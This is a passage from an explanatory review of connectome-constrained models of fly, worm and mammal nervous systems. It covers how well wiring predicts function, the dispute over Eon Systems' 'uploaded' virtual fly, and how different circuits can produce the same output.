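The team also tested grooming, which uses a separate circuit. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. Judging by the counts alone, both groups should activate it, but in the model only the first did so strongly. Calcium imaging in flies gave the same result. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's input. The team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

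### What 91% accuracy means

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiments. Most of these came from one large screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in both the model and living flies. It recorded whether the proboscis moved:

| | Moved in the fly | Did not move in the fly |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
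| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, which is probably the source of the higher figure that some accounts give for the whole study. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so a program that always predicted "no movement" would have been right about 92 types, or 87%. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move the proboscis, with only one false alarm. Outside the screen, where yes and no answers were more evenly balanced, its accuracy was 84%.

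These scores are for coarse questions, such as whether a cell responds or whether silencing it matters. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the absolute firing rates to be accurate. The review *Connectomes* argues that point-neuron models can predict only what populations of neurons do, because they leave out each cell's branches and excitability. The fly results suggest that this limit is not absolute, because they concern a single neuron, MN9, on each side of the brain. However, they cover little more than whether that neuron fires.

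Two of the failures have likely explanations. In living flies, activating a neuron type called Phantom extends the proboscis, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which helps to drive MN9. If the second neuron is normally active, silencing it frees the third to help drive MN9. In the model the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

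The other failure involved Usnea, a type of neuron that flies need for feeding but that appeared unimportant in the simulation. The team suspected that these neurons work through neuropeptides, which a wiring diagram does not show. When the researchers targeted only these neurons and reduced an enzyme needed to process neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as when they silenced the neurons.

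### Training the missing values on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether knowing a circuit's job could make up for not knowing its electrical properties. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They combined partial maps into one pattern of connections and repeated it across 721 columns, much as the real system repeats across the facets of the eye. The model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types.

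Anatomy determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. Separate data on the neurotransmitters and receptors of each cell type determined whether a connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Training determined 734 other values: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type of neuron, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, the team would have had to estimate well over a million values.

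The network received film clips and was trained to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A second, smaller network, the decoder, converted the first network's activity into this estimate. The decoder received the activity at a single instant, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the simulated fly neurons had to detect it. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model from different starting values and focused on the ten that performed best. They tested the models on the flashes and moving edges shown to flies in 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and experiments had established the preference of 32 types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, while the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted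 which two families of neuron, T4 and T5, detect the direction of motion.

Removing one constraint at a time showed what each contributed. With the real wiring but random electrical properties, the network still predicted neurons' preferences for light or dark well, but predicted their preferences for direction of motion poorly. A trained network given only a list of which cell types connect to which predicted neural activity poorly in general. Preference for light or dark follows largely from the signs of the connections, but preference for direction also depends on timing, which the wiring doesn't specify.

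Knowing the circuit's wiring and task did not fully determine how its neurons respond, because the 50 models constrained by both still disagreed. One neuron subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in living flies. In some models it responded to upward motion, in others to downward motion, and in the rest to no particular direction. These groups' average errors on the film task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group had the lowest error, but it was less than 0.4% below that of the group with the opposite preference.

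A single measurement can remove much of the ambiguity. When the researchers kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, two of the cell types that feed into it also had the right preferences. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* tests this idea more generally, using an artificial network in place of a brain. A second network gets the same connections but not the same electrical properties, and learns to match the activity of a few of the first network's neurons. It can then predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number of neurons it needs to match depends on the complexity of the first network's overall activity, not on the network's size, which is encouraging for modelling larger brains.

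According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin at Stanford found in new recordings from flies that connectome models largely predict whether a visual neuron responds more to light or dark. Other predictions failed. Many models are built on the assumption that larger neurons respond to a larger part of the visual field, but this was not true in the flies. Some cell types with similar connections also responded differently from each other. Clandinin compares the models to a pointillist painting, which is recognisable as a whole even though no single dot should be taken literally.

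### A compass with uneven wiring

The fly's sense of direction is a harder test because it seems to require very precise connections. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain acts as a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and it moves around the ring as the fly turns. In the standard ring attractor theory, active neurons excite their neighbours and suppress the rest, so the patch sustains itself. Every position on the ring has to be equally stable. If the connections favour one position even slightly, the patch slides towards it and the fly loses track of its heading.

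Real wiring is irregular, which should make such a compass unreliable. *From Synapses to Dynamics* (Duan, Dong and Fiete, 2025) kept the irregularities in the measured connections and trained the unknown properties by cell type instead of separately for each neuron. The model could hold a heading, update it correctly at a range of turning speeds, and reproduce known features of the living circuit.

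The model had too few adjustable values to correct each irregular connection individually, so the result is good evidence that an irregular circuit can work as a compass. It is weaker evidence that anyone could have discovered the compass from the wiring, because the researchers knew what the circuit was for. Ila Fiete acknowledges this problem in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, saying that the challenge will be to extend such methods to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

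Trained values can also depend on which map the model uses, and may compensate for that map's errors. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies do, and that such differences break trained models of the compass.

Another way to test the wiring is to compare it with a scrambled version, as Shiu and colleagues did for feeding. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) repeats this kind of comparison for many settings of the unmeasured values. In the mushroom body, where flies learn about smells, whether the real wiring retained a memory better than the scrambled one depended on one of these values, the share of active cells that belonged to a particular subtype. A comparison at only one setting could have supported either conclusion.

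### A walking rhythm from random neurons

In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) modelled 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs, most of them in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Each neuron had an equation for its firing rate, similar to the one that region-dynamics models use for a whole region. The connectome supplied the connections, and the team drew the other 18,416 values at random from plausible ranges. They repeated each simulation with new values so that no result could depend on a single set.

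Many animals can walk without rhythmic signals from the brain, so biologists had long assumed that a circuit in the cord turns a steady command into a rhythm, but they had not identified it in any animal. Pugliese and colleagues activated, one at a time, 933 excitatory neurons that carry commands from the brain and looked for rhythmic activity in the motor neurons of the legs. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm. One of the strongest was DNg100, which other researchers already knew could make a headless fly walk.

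The team tested two predictions from the simulation in headless flies. The first was that stronger activation of DNg100 would make the legs step faster, and it did. The second was that DNb08, a neuron type whose function nobody had investigated, would also produce a rhythm. When the researchers activated it with light, the flies moved their legs rhythmically, as insects do when they search for a foothold.

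To find the source of the rhythm, the team deleted neurons one by one and kept only those the rhythm needed. In 62% of 1,024 attempts, the same three cells remained. E1 excites E2, E2 excites the inhibitory cell I1, and I1 inhibits both of the others. A steady command therefore activates E1 and then E2, until I1 shuts them down. I1 then loses its input and stops firing, and the cycle starts again.

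A simplified loop shows why three cells are enough and what sets the speed. Suppose that each cell affects only the next one, that I1 inhibits only E1, and that all three have the same time constant τ. A rhythm of frequency f reaches each cell, which passes it on after a delay. Measured as an angle φ, with 360 degrees for a full cycle, the delay satisfies tan φ = 2πfτ. To keep going, the rhythm has to return to E1 in step with itself. Inhibition turns it upside down, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, so the three cells have to supply the other 180, or 60 each:

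2πfτ = tan 60° = 1.73, so f = 1.73 / (2πτ)

If τ is 20 milliseconds, the frequency is 13.8 cycles per second. Each cell also multiplies the rhythm's amplitude by cos 60°, or one half, so the rhythm dies out unless each connection at least doubles the signal. With only two cells, each would have to delay the rhythm by 90 degrees, which a cell of this kind can't quite reach.

Pugliese and colleagues calculated that their three-cell circuit would run at about 14 cycles per second, and living flies take roughly 7 to 15 steps per second. The wiring explains why the circuit has a rhythm, but the match in speed depends a good deal on the assumed time constants, which did not come from the wiring. With a time constant of 40 milliseconds, the simplified loop would run at only 6.9 cycles per second.

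The rhythm did not depend on exact synapse counts, since it survived random errors of up to 10% in the connection strengths, which is close to the uncertainty in the map. A second map, from a female, gave a four-cell circuit that also included E1 and E2 but had a different inhibitory cell. In the full network, silencing E1 or E2 abolished the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory cells could replace it. Nobody had tested this in living flies when the study appeared, because no genetic method could target these cells alone.

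The model did not produce realistic walking. The left and right legs moved with no consistent relation to each other, and some important leg muscles received no signal. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) describes a second study that may explain the lack of coordination between the legs. Salil Bidaye's group traced connections directly from the command neurons and found a five-cell circuit that inhibits its counterpart on the opposite side. Only one of its cells belongs to the three-cell circuit, and neither group knows exactly why the results differ. The overlap supports the idea of a dedicated circuit, but researchers have not settled which cells it contains.

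### Joining the brain to the nerve cord

These models cover either the brain or the nerve cord because the early maps of the two came from different animals. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because the whole circuit, from taste to muscle command, is inside the brain. For most other movements, the commands travel through the neck to the nerve cord, which the brain map did not include.

Two newer maps each cover the brain and nerve cord of a single fly. One is the male fly map. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (*Nature*, 2026) presents the other, from a female, which a team of 155 people spent about 39 person-years correcting. With either map, a researcher can follow a signal from a sense organ to a muscle without matching up the neurons of two different flies.

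The female map already gives a picture of how the fly controls its body. The team followed signals through the connections to estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other, producing about 24 billion scores. The strongest influences on a motor neuron usually come from sensors in the same part of the body. Longer connections coordinate these local loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation supervise them. The scores do not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the team says they cannot replace experiments. The map is also incomplete, since only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides.

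*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) turned the female map into a spiking network without changing the values from the feeding model. It tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour against criteria written down in advance. Seven passed, including the response to sugar, its suppression by bitter tastes and the detection of approaching objects. Four others worked only in part or only with additions to the model, and four failed.

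In most of the results, a pathway could activate its target if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's incoming synapses. The giant fibre, a large neuron that makes the fly jump when a threat approaches, is an exception in the living fly. It has only 13 synapses with the motor neuron for the jump, about 0.5% of that cell's input, so in the model it never activated that cell. In the living fly, gap junctions, which the map lacks, also link the two neurons. The model's giant fibre did activate the motor neuron once the researchers added an electrical link worth about 100 synapses on each side.

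The simulated smell circuit was too active. An odour activated 68% of the main cells of the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, and different odours activated nearly the same cells. Once started, the activity continued even without an odour. The researchers traced this to a class of excitatory neurons. Reducing the strength of their connections to 15% of the original value brought the number of active cells close to that in a real fly. The effect of a synapse apparently varies across the brain, whereas the feeding model had assumed it was the same everywhere.

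Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body in arenas with walls and odour sources. The virtual fly reached 95% of the sources. When they rewired the network at random, keeping the number and sign of each neuron's connections, the fly reached 18%. When they replayed the successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached only 2%, so the original fly was steering by smell rather than following a fixed route.

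This is a more demanding result than moving a proboscis, but the wiring did not produce it alone. A fixed rule converted the firing of leg motor neurons into steps, so the experiment tested navigation rather than walking. A neuron that turns a living fly towards one side turned the virtual fly the other way. Some popular demonstrations depend even more on parts added to the wiring. Mineault examined several that followed the release of the male map and found that most did not show a complete loop from the senses to movement. One of them, a virtual fly that plays the video game Beat Saber, had learned one song and made little use of what it saw.

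### Why the worm is still unsolved

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a wiring diagram of them since 1986, but they have not managed to emulate the worm's brain activity. Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student working on this problem, told the McGovern Institute that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, provide the strongest evidence for this view. They activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on anatomy. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside synapses. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* finds that the groups of neurons in a model based on wiring also differ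 from those in the measured signals, although the comparison is imperfect because the two data sets don't contain all the same cells.

Lei Ma's team built BAAIWorm, a model of the worm C. elegans, using measurements of neural activity as well as the connectome. The National Biomedical Imaging Center announced it in December 2024 in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*. The model connects 136 neurons with realistic branches to a simulated body in a three-dimensional environment, and the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as real worms do. Because the team used both kinds of data to build the brain, this success does not show how much the wiring contributed. The model also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, too few for the minimal emulation that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues define.

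The fly and worm results don't by themselves show that a worm is harder to model, because the two studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether activating one group of cells switches on another, in pathways with a clear purpose. Randi and colleagues measured how strongly, how quickly and in which direction signals travel between thousands of pairs of neurons, whatever their purpose. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Some features of the worm do make it harder to model, though. Few of its neurons spike, so the usual equation fits them poorly, and its neurons communicate to a considerable extent through chemicals that no wiring diagram shows.

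### Where wiring predicts function

The fly models differ in how much their builders had to add to the connectome, and each type of test exposed a different weakness:

| Model | Values added to the wiring | Main checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues: whole brain | The same properties for every neuron, with one fitted value | 164 predictions about feeding and grooming | No resting activity or neuropeptides |
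| Lappalainen and colleagues: motion vision | 734 values from training on films | Recordings from 26 studies | Several solutions with almost equal scores |
| *From Synapses to Dynamics*: compass | Properties of each cell type, from training | Known physiology | Needs a circuit with a known function |
| Pugliese and colleagues: front legs | 18,416 random values | Activation of command neurons in headless flies | No coordination between legs |
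| Minnick and colleagues: brain and cord | The values of the feeding model | 15 known pathways and a navigation task | No electrical links, and far too many active cells in the smell circuit |

Connectome models are best at predicting which cells a strong sensory signal will reach and whether those cells start or stop a movement. Such signals often cross only a few synapses and dominate the cells they reach, so moderate errors in the neurons' modelled electrical properties don't matter much. The models can also predict a more complicated pattern, such as the walking rhythm, if many different model settings produce it.

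Connectome models' predictions become less reliable when cells are active without input, when signals do not use chemical synapses, or when the result depends on exact timing. Feedback loops, such as those in the smell circuit, are especially difficult to model because a small error returns to the cells that caused it. Several of these problems probably occur together in most of a mammal's cortex.

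### From insects to mammals

The zebrafish larva is the only vertebrate in which researchers can record nearly the whole brain cell by cell, so it allows a direct test that is impossible in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standard benchmarks of this kind, in which a model receives the connectome and recordings of past activity and must predict what the neurons will do next.

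A high score on such a benchmark would not by itself show that the wiring helps. Much of a brain's activity changes slowly, so a program could do fairly well over short periods by assuming that every neuron will stay as active as it was. A useful test compares a model with this simple forecast, and then with the same model without the connectome. Only the second comparison measures the value of the wiring. When Zanichelli and colleagues published their report in September 2025, people were still correcting the maps of larval zebrafish brains, and datasets with both recordings and wiring from the same animal were exceptionally rare.

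In mice, researchers have so far mostly predicted neural activity and mapped wiring in separate projects. The Stanford model of the mouse visual cortex learned from recordings, and with enough of them, it can predict the activity of a group of neurons even if no one knows how they are connected. Anatomists have found that the connections in mouse visual cortex follow rules. One map, described in The Transmitter, covers more than 70,000 synapses and includes 1,188 excitatory and 164 inhibitory neurons. Different types of inhibitory cell tend to connect to different excitatory cells, so cell types could help researchers model the mouse cortex, as they did with the fly.

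The number of connections in cortex may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each network's activity from its connections and its task. The typical correlation between the original and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. A cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex has enough synapses to connect at most 4% of the possible pairs of neurons, so by this measure it is sparse. However, the digit networks were small and lacked the feedback loops that are common in cortex.

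Learning is a more serious difference. Mineault points out that fly brains are highly stereotyped and that their wiring drives function, whereas in mammalian cortex much of the function comes from learning. Modellers of the fly can combine maps and recordings from different animals because a named cell does much the same job in each. They can also give all cells of one type the same properties. Two neighbouring cells in mouse cortex may belong to the same type but respond to different things because of what the mouse has experienced, so modellers could learn little about either cell from another mouse's data.

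The connectome of a single mouse could still be useful, because learning changes synapses and the map would record many of those changes. In the digit networks, adding even rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9, however dense the connections were. A mouse map would therefore be much more useful if researchers could infer each synapse's strength from its appearance. They would still have to identify the task, which is much harder for most of cortex than for a circuit that detects motion.

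Mammals may perform some of the same computations as the fly, even where their wiring differs. Rodents have neurons that track the direction of the head much as the fly's compass does, according to *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*. The evidence for walking is less clear. Some studies suggest that in mammals the walking rhythm comes from a large network and not from a small dedicated circuit, The Transmitter reports. If so, deleting neurons until only a few remain would not identify the source of the rhythm.

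A model of cortex would also have to keep learning. Most of these fly models have fixed connections, which is reasonable for an unchanging reflex. Minnick and colleagues included one form of learning, in which dopamine weakens some of the mushroom body's output connections, and their virtual fly came to avoid an odour it had previously approached. They knew which synapses to change and when, because biologists have studied this circuit for decades. Nobody has a comparable rule for most synapses in a mouse's cortex.

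## Can a model behave correctly for the wrong reasons?

Minnick and colleagues built a virtual fly that found almost every odour source, although one of its steering neurons worked the wrong way round. Successful behaviour can hide errors like this because it shows only that the system works as a whole. In an extreme case from 2026, a simulated fly walked realistically with a worm's brain.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

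Bingni Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues call their model the digital sphinx. They took the 302-neuron connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. They joined this network to a simulated fly with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensors for the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. The sensors were connected at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects smells in the worm could receive the angle of a fly's leg joint.

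The last part was a decoder, an artificial neural network that converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The team trained only the decoder, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to raise a score. Here the score measured how closely the leg movements matched those recorded from real flies. After training, the joint angles and the coordination between the legs were highly realistic.

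A decoder can do a lot with very little. Suppose two neurons produce the signals sin t and cos t, which rise and fall at the same rate but a quarter of a cycle apart. Three times the first plus four times the second gives a wave of height 5, which runs 53 degrees ahead of the first signal:

3 sin t + 4 cos t = 5 sin(t + 53°)

Weights of −3 and −4 give the same wave half a cycle later, which would suit a leg that alternates with the first. Training can adjust the weights to give each leg a swing of any size and timing, whatever the two neurons do in the worm.

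The worm neurons in the sphinx were active in a regular cycle because sensors in the stepping legs drove them, though the same activity could suggest that the neurons generated the walking rhythm. Tuthill and colleagues call the model biologically meaningless because its neurons no longer serve their original functions and have no counterparts in the fly, which has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has altogether. They expect a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

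Tuthill and colleagues didn't test that expectation. When *eLife* published their paper with its reviews in August 2026, the editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid, but one reviewer asked for that test and for a comparison with a shuffled worm connectome. Two reviewers also questioned whether the model was as meaningless as its makers said, because worms crawl by rhythmic bending and the decoder might have been using a real rhythm-making circuit. One of the two suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with visual navigation or an internal compass.

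These are fair objections. The sphinx shows that the wrong brain can produce realistic walking, but walking is an easy behaviour to get this way because a decoder can build it from almost any steady rhythm. The same reviewer's harder question was how anyone would have found out that the model was wrong if the network in the middle had been a fly's brain.

### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

Two weeks before the sphinx appeared, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards pieces of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Al Bawaba's *'Humans are next'* (2026) reported that scientists had uploaded a fruit fly's brain into a computer. According to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, made the same claim in a post.

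Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The whole-brain model by Shiu and colleagues calculates how the rest of the brain responds.
3. Software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into commands. Two pairs of neurons, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
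4. Ready-made controllers carry out the commands, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

The controllers belong to NeuroMechFly, a published simulation of the fly's body with 87 joints, and had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. In a living fly, the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control walking, and Eon's model includes none of them. Eon also added the model of motion vision by Lappalainen and colleagues, but calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on the simulated fly's behavior.

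The connectome therefore selected the behaviour and steered, while the controllers moved the legs. Preserving Hope argues that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward) would have produced much the same video. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly.

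Both criticisms are right about the video, but they don't show that the brain model is wrong. The evidence for the model comes from Shiu and colleagues, who had already tested its feeding and grooming pathways in living flies. The video adds almost no evidence because Eon didn't show what happens when the connectome is removed or scrambled. Minnick and colleagues later ran this kind of comparison with their own virtual fly, and scrambling the wiring ruined its navigation.

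Eon Systems acknowledges most of the limits of its fly model. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and they read signals from only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing from the model. The company writes that its results do not prove that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

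The dispute was mainly about the word "uploaded". Andregg told The Verge that uploading has different levels. Preserving Hope replies that the model by Shiu and colleagues would then have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that "embodied model" might be a better name. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for agreed definitions and criteria for success, so that a video is not enough to settle such disputes.

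### Does the real wiring make walking easier?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, made the comparison that the sphinx and the Eon fly lacked. Their controller, FlyGM, passes signals through the fixed connections of the fly's brain, from sensory neurons to output neurons. Most of the rest is trained. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of one voltage and has its own learned properties, and all the neurons share a learned rule for responding to input. One trained network converts 1,253 measurements from the body and eyes into input for the neurons, and another converts the neurons' output into 59 commands. FlyGM first learned to imitate a program that already controlled the simulated fly, then improved through reinforcement learning.

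Jin and colleagues gave the same training to networks with other wiring. In the rewired network, every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but got new partners. The random network kept only the total numbers of neurons and connections. The figures are errors in the fly's orientation, in degrees:

| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning, 4 radians/s | Turning, 7 radians/s |
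|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM without synapse counts or signs | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Random network | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring gives the lowest errors, so it helps the controller learn. But the fly also walks with a rewired connectome, or with an ordinary network that has no biological structure. Walking is therefore no evidence that the controller has the right connections, and the size of the error is only a hint that it does.

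Part of FlyGM's lead in the fastest turn comes from its synapse counts and signs, which the rewired and random networks lacked because their connections all had equal strength. Without the counts and signs, FlyGM's error rises from 8.29 to 11.00 degrees, which accounts for about half of its lead over the rewired network. The other half comes from which neurons connect to which. When the researchers also removed the neurons' individual properties, the error was 13.23 degrees, so close to the rewired network's 13.55 that the difference could be chance.

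The signs of FlyGM's connections are doubtful because Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory. That is normal in mammals, but in the fly's brain glutamate often inhibits. The model apparently learned to walk regardless. Jin and colleagues also report that sensory, central and motor neurons developed distinct patterns of activity in FlyGM but not in the random network. That comparison is weak because the random network was by far the worst walker. They also did not check the activity of individual neurons against recordings.

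Mineault is blunter about some of the amateur demonstrations that followed the release of the male fly map, writing that "the connectome is beside the point" when a very flexible trained controller sits on top of it.

### Two circuits with the same output

All these cases involve underdetermination, in which the available data fit several models with different inner workings. The smallest example needs one neuron. It receives an input through a connection of a certain weight, then multiplies the result by its gain, which is how strongly it responds. With an input of 1, a gain of 2 and a weight of 3 give an output of 6, and so do a gain of 3 and a weight of 2. Some experiments separate the two circuits and others cannot:

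| Experiment | Gain 2, weight 3 | Gain 3, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input of 1 | 6 | 6 |
| New input of 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Connection silenced | 0 | 0 |
| Weight doubled | 12 | 12 |
| Weight raised by 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Gain raised by 1 | 9 | 8 |

Two circuits can both multiply every input by 6, one with a connection weight of 3 and a gain of 2, the other with a weight of 2 and a gain of 3. No new input would reveal the difference, and neither would silencing the connection, since both outputs would fall to zero. Raising the weight by 1 would reveal it, because the first circuit would then multiply its input by 8 and the second by 9. A modeller who used the wrong pair of values could therefore predict every recorded output correctly and still be wrong about the effect of a drug that strengthens the synapse.

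A direct measurement also settles the question. If a connectome showed that the weight was 3, the gain would have to be 2.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Real circuits have many more values, and therefore many more ways to reach the same result. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) counted these ways in a model of the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three groups of neurons in the nervous system of the lobster's stomach fire in turn. They reduced the circuit to three model cells and seven synapses, then tested every combination of five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, a total of 20,250,000 circuits.

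About 4 million of the roughly 20 million circuits fired in the right order. These then faced a stricter test, which required 15 features of a circuit's rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the normal range recorded from 99 lobsters. 452,516 circuits still passed. They included all 150 combinations of model cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum.

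The lobsters' natural variation did not explain the result either. Prinz and colleagues picked one circuit with a medium-paced rhythm and still found 633 others within 10% of it on all 15 features. Across these circuits, most of the synapses ranged from very weak to very strong. In the larger set of circuits that passed, one synapse was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters, so matching the output did constrain that synapse's strength while leaving the others open.

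Biologists call this degeneracy, where different structures perform the same function, and it seems to occur in living animals as well as in models. Earlier measurements had found that the membrane currents of the same neuron can differ severalfold between animals. Modellers therefore have to be careful when combining data from several animals, because the averaged values can produce behaviour that none of the animals show. Suppose a neuron's output depends on its gain multiplied by a weight. An animal with a gain of 1 and a weight of 6 and another with a gain of 6 and a weight of 1 both produce 6, but a model using their average gain and weight, 3.5 each, produces 12.25.

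Circuits that behave alike at rest can react differently to a disturbance. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 versions of the pyloric model, a three-cell rhythm generator, with similar rhythms. The researchers changed each version's values at random, by increasing amounts, until the rhythm failed. Some versions tolerated much more change than others, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in the cells' membrane properties than in the synapses. This is a problem for building a model from a connectome, which records synapses but not membrane properties, though such a small circuit may not be typical of the brain.

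The same thing happens in models of a mammal's hippocampus. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* compares four models of the dentate gyrus that were about equally good at giving similar inputs distinct patterns of activity. The models' synapses differed greatly, and in one model an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired.

The number of solutions a modeller finds also depends on how strict the test is. *ApproxBrain* (2026) reports a search for the smallest set of neurons in a connectome model that could still perform its task. With an error tolerance of 0.05, the search found only one minimal set, a previously published circuit. With a tolerance of 0.10, at least three different sets worked. Removing one cell from the published circuit raised the error to 0.912, but replacing it with a different cell brought the error down to 0.078,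 so a circuit can depend on a cell that another version of it does without.

### How many neurons must be recorded?

A connectome leaves much about a network undetermined, so modellers need to know how many recordings would determine the rest. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million possible connections. If a connectome supplies all of them, and each neuron has an unknown gain and resting level, only 2,000 values remain to be found.

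In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out what recordings can add to a connectome. They gave one artificial network (the student) the same connections as another (the teacher), but the student had to learn gains and resting levels from recordings of a few of the teacher's neurons. They based two of the teachers on fly connectomes, one of a movement circuit in the larva and one of the compass circuit in the adult.

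The number of recordings the student needs depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it. The compass has low dimensionality because a couple of numbers are enough to locate its active patch, whether the ring has fifty neurons or five thousand. A few recordings reveal the patch's position, and the wiring then determines what the other neurons should be doing. If every neuron varied independently, recording some would reveal little about the others.

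Without the connectome, the student model could not predict the unrecorded neurons. The wiring and the recordings are therefore much more useful together than separately, and researchers can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record first. But the student has an advantage over a scientist, because it uses the same type of equation as its teacher and lacks only the right values. A brain has neuropeptides, electrical junctions and branching cells, and a student without these could match the recorded neurons by giving the others the wrong gains. No one knows how many independent patterns of activity a whole brain produces over days of varied behaviour.

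### The same errors and reaction times

Functional models have more freedom than the student network because no connectome constrains them. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task from different starting values, often learn different mechanisms. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* reports that some trained networks switched between rhythms by changing the rhythms' strength, while others switched through interference between out-of-step rhythms. It also cites a memory task that some networks solve using the rate of their activity and others using its timing.

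Behaviour is a poor guide to how models differ internally. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* compares trained networks by their outputs, activity and connection strengths. The amount of variation in activity did not track the amount of variation in behaviour.

A model can also match human reaction times without using the same process as people. If people take 40 milliseconds longer to answer for each item they hold in memory, they may be checking the items one at a time. They may also be checking all the items at once, dividing a fixed amount of mental effort among them, so that four items each take four times as long as one. Either way, checking four items takes 160 milliseconds. Interrupting people after 80 milliseconds would distinguish the two accounts, because they would have finished two items under the first and none under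 the second. Spaun's human-like counting times support a step-by-step process, but they can't by themselves rule out every alternative.

Models can also produce the same errors through different mechanisms. Spaun recalls the start of a list well, as people do, because it rehearses those items. A rival model could produce the same pattern by paying less attention to each new item. Having volunteers repeat an irrelevant word aloud while they hear the list could help distinguish the two explanations, because it would largely prevent rehearsal. The advantage of early items should shrink if it comes from rehearsal, but remain if it comes from declining attention.

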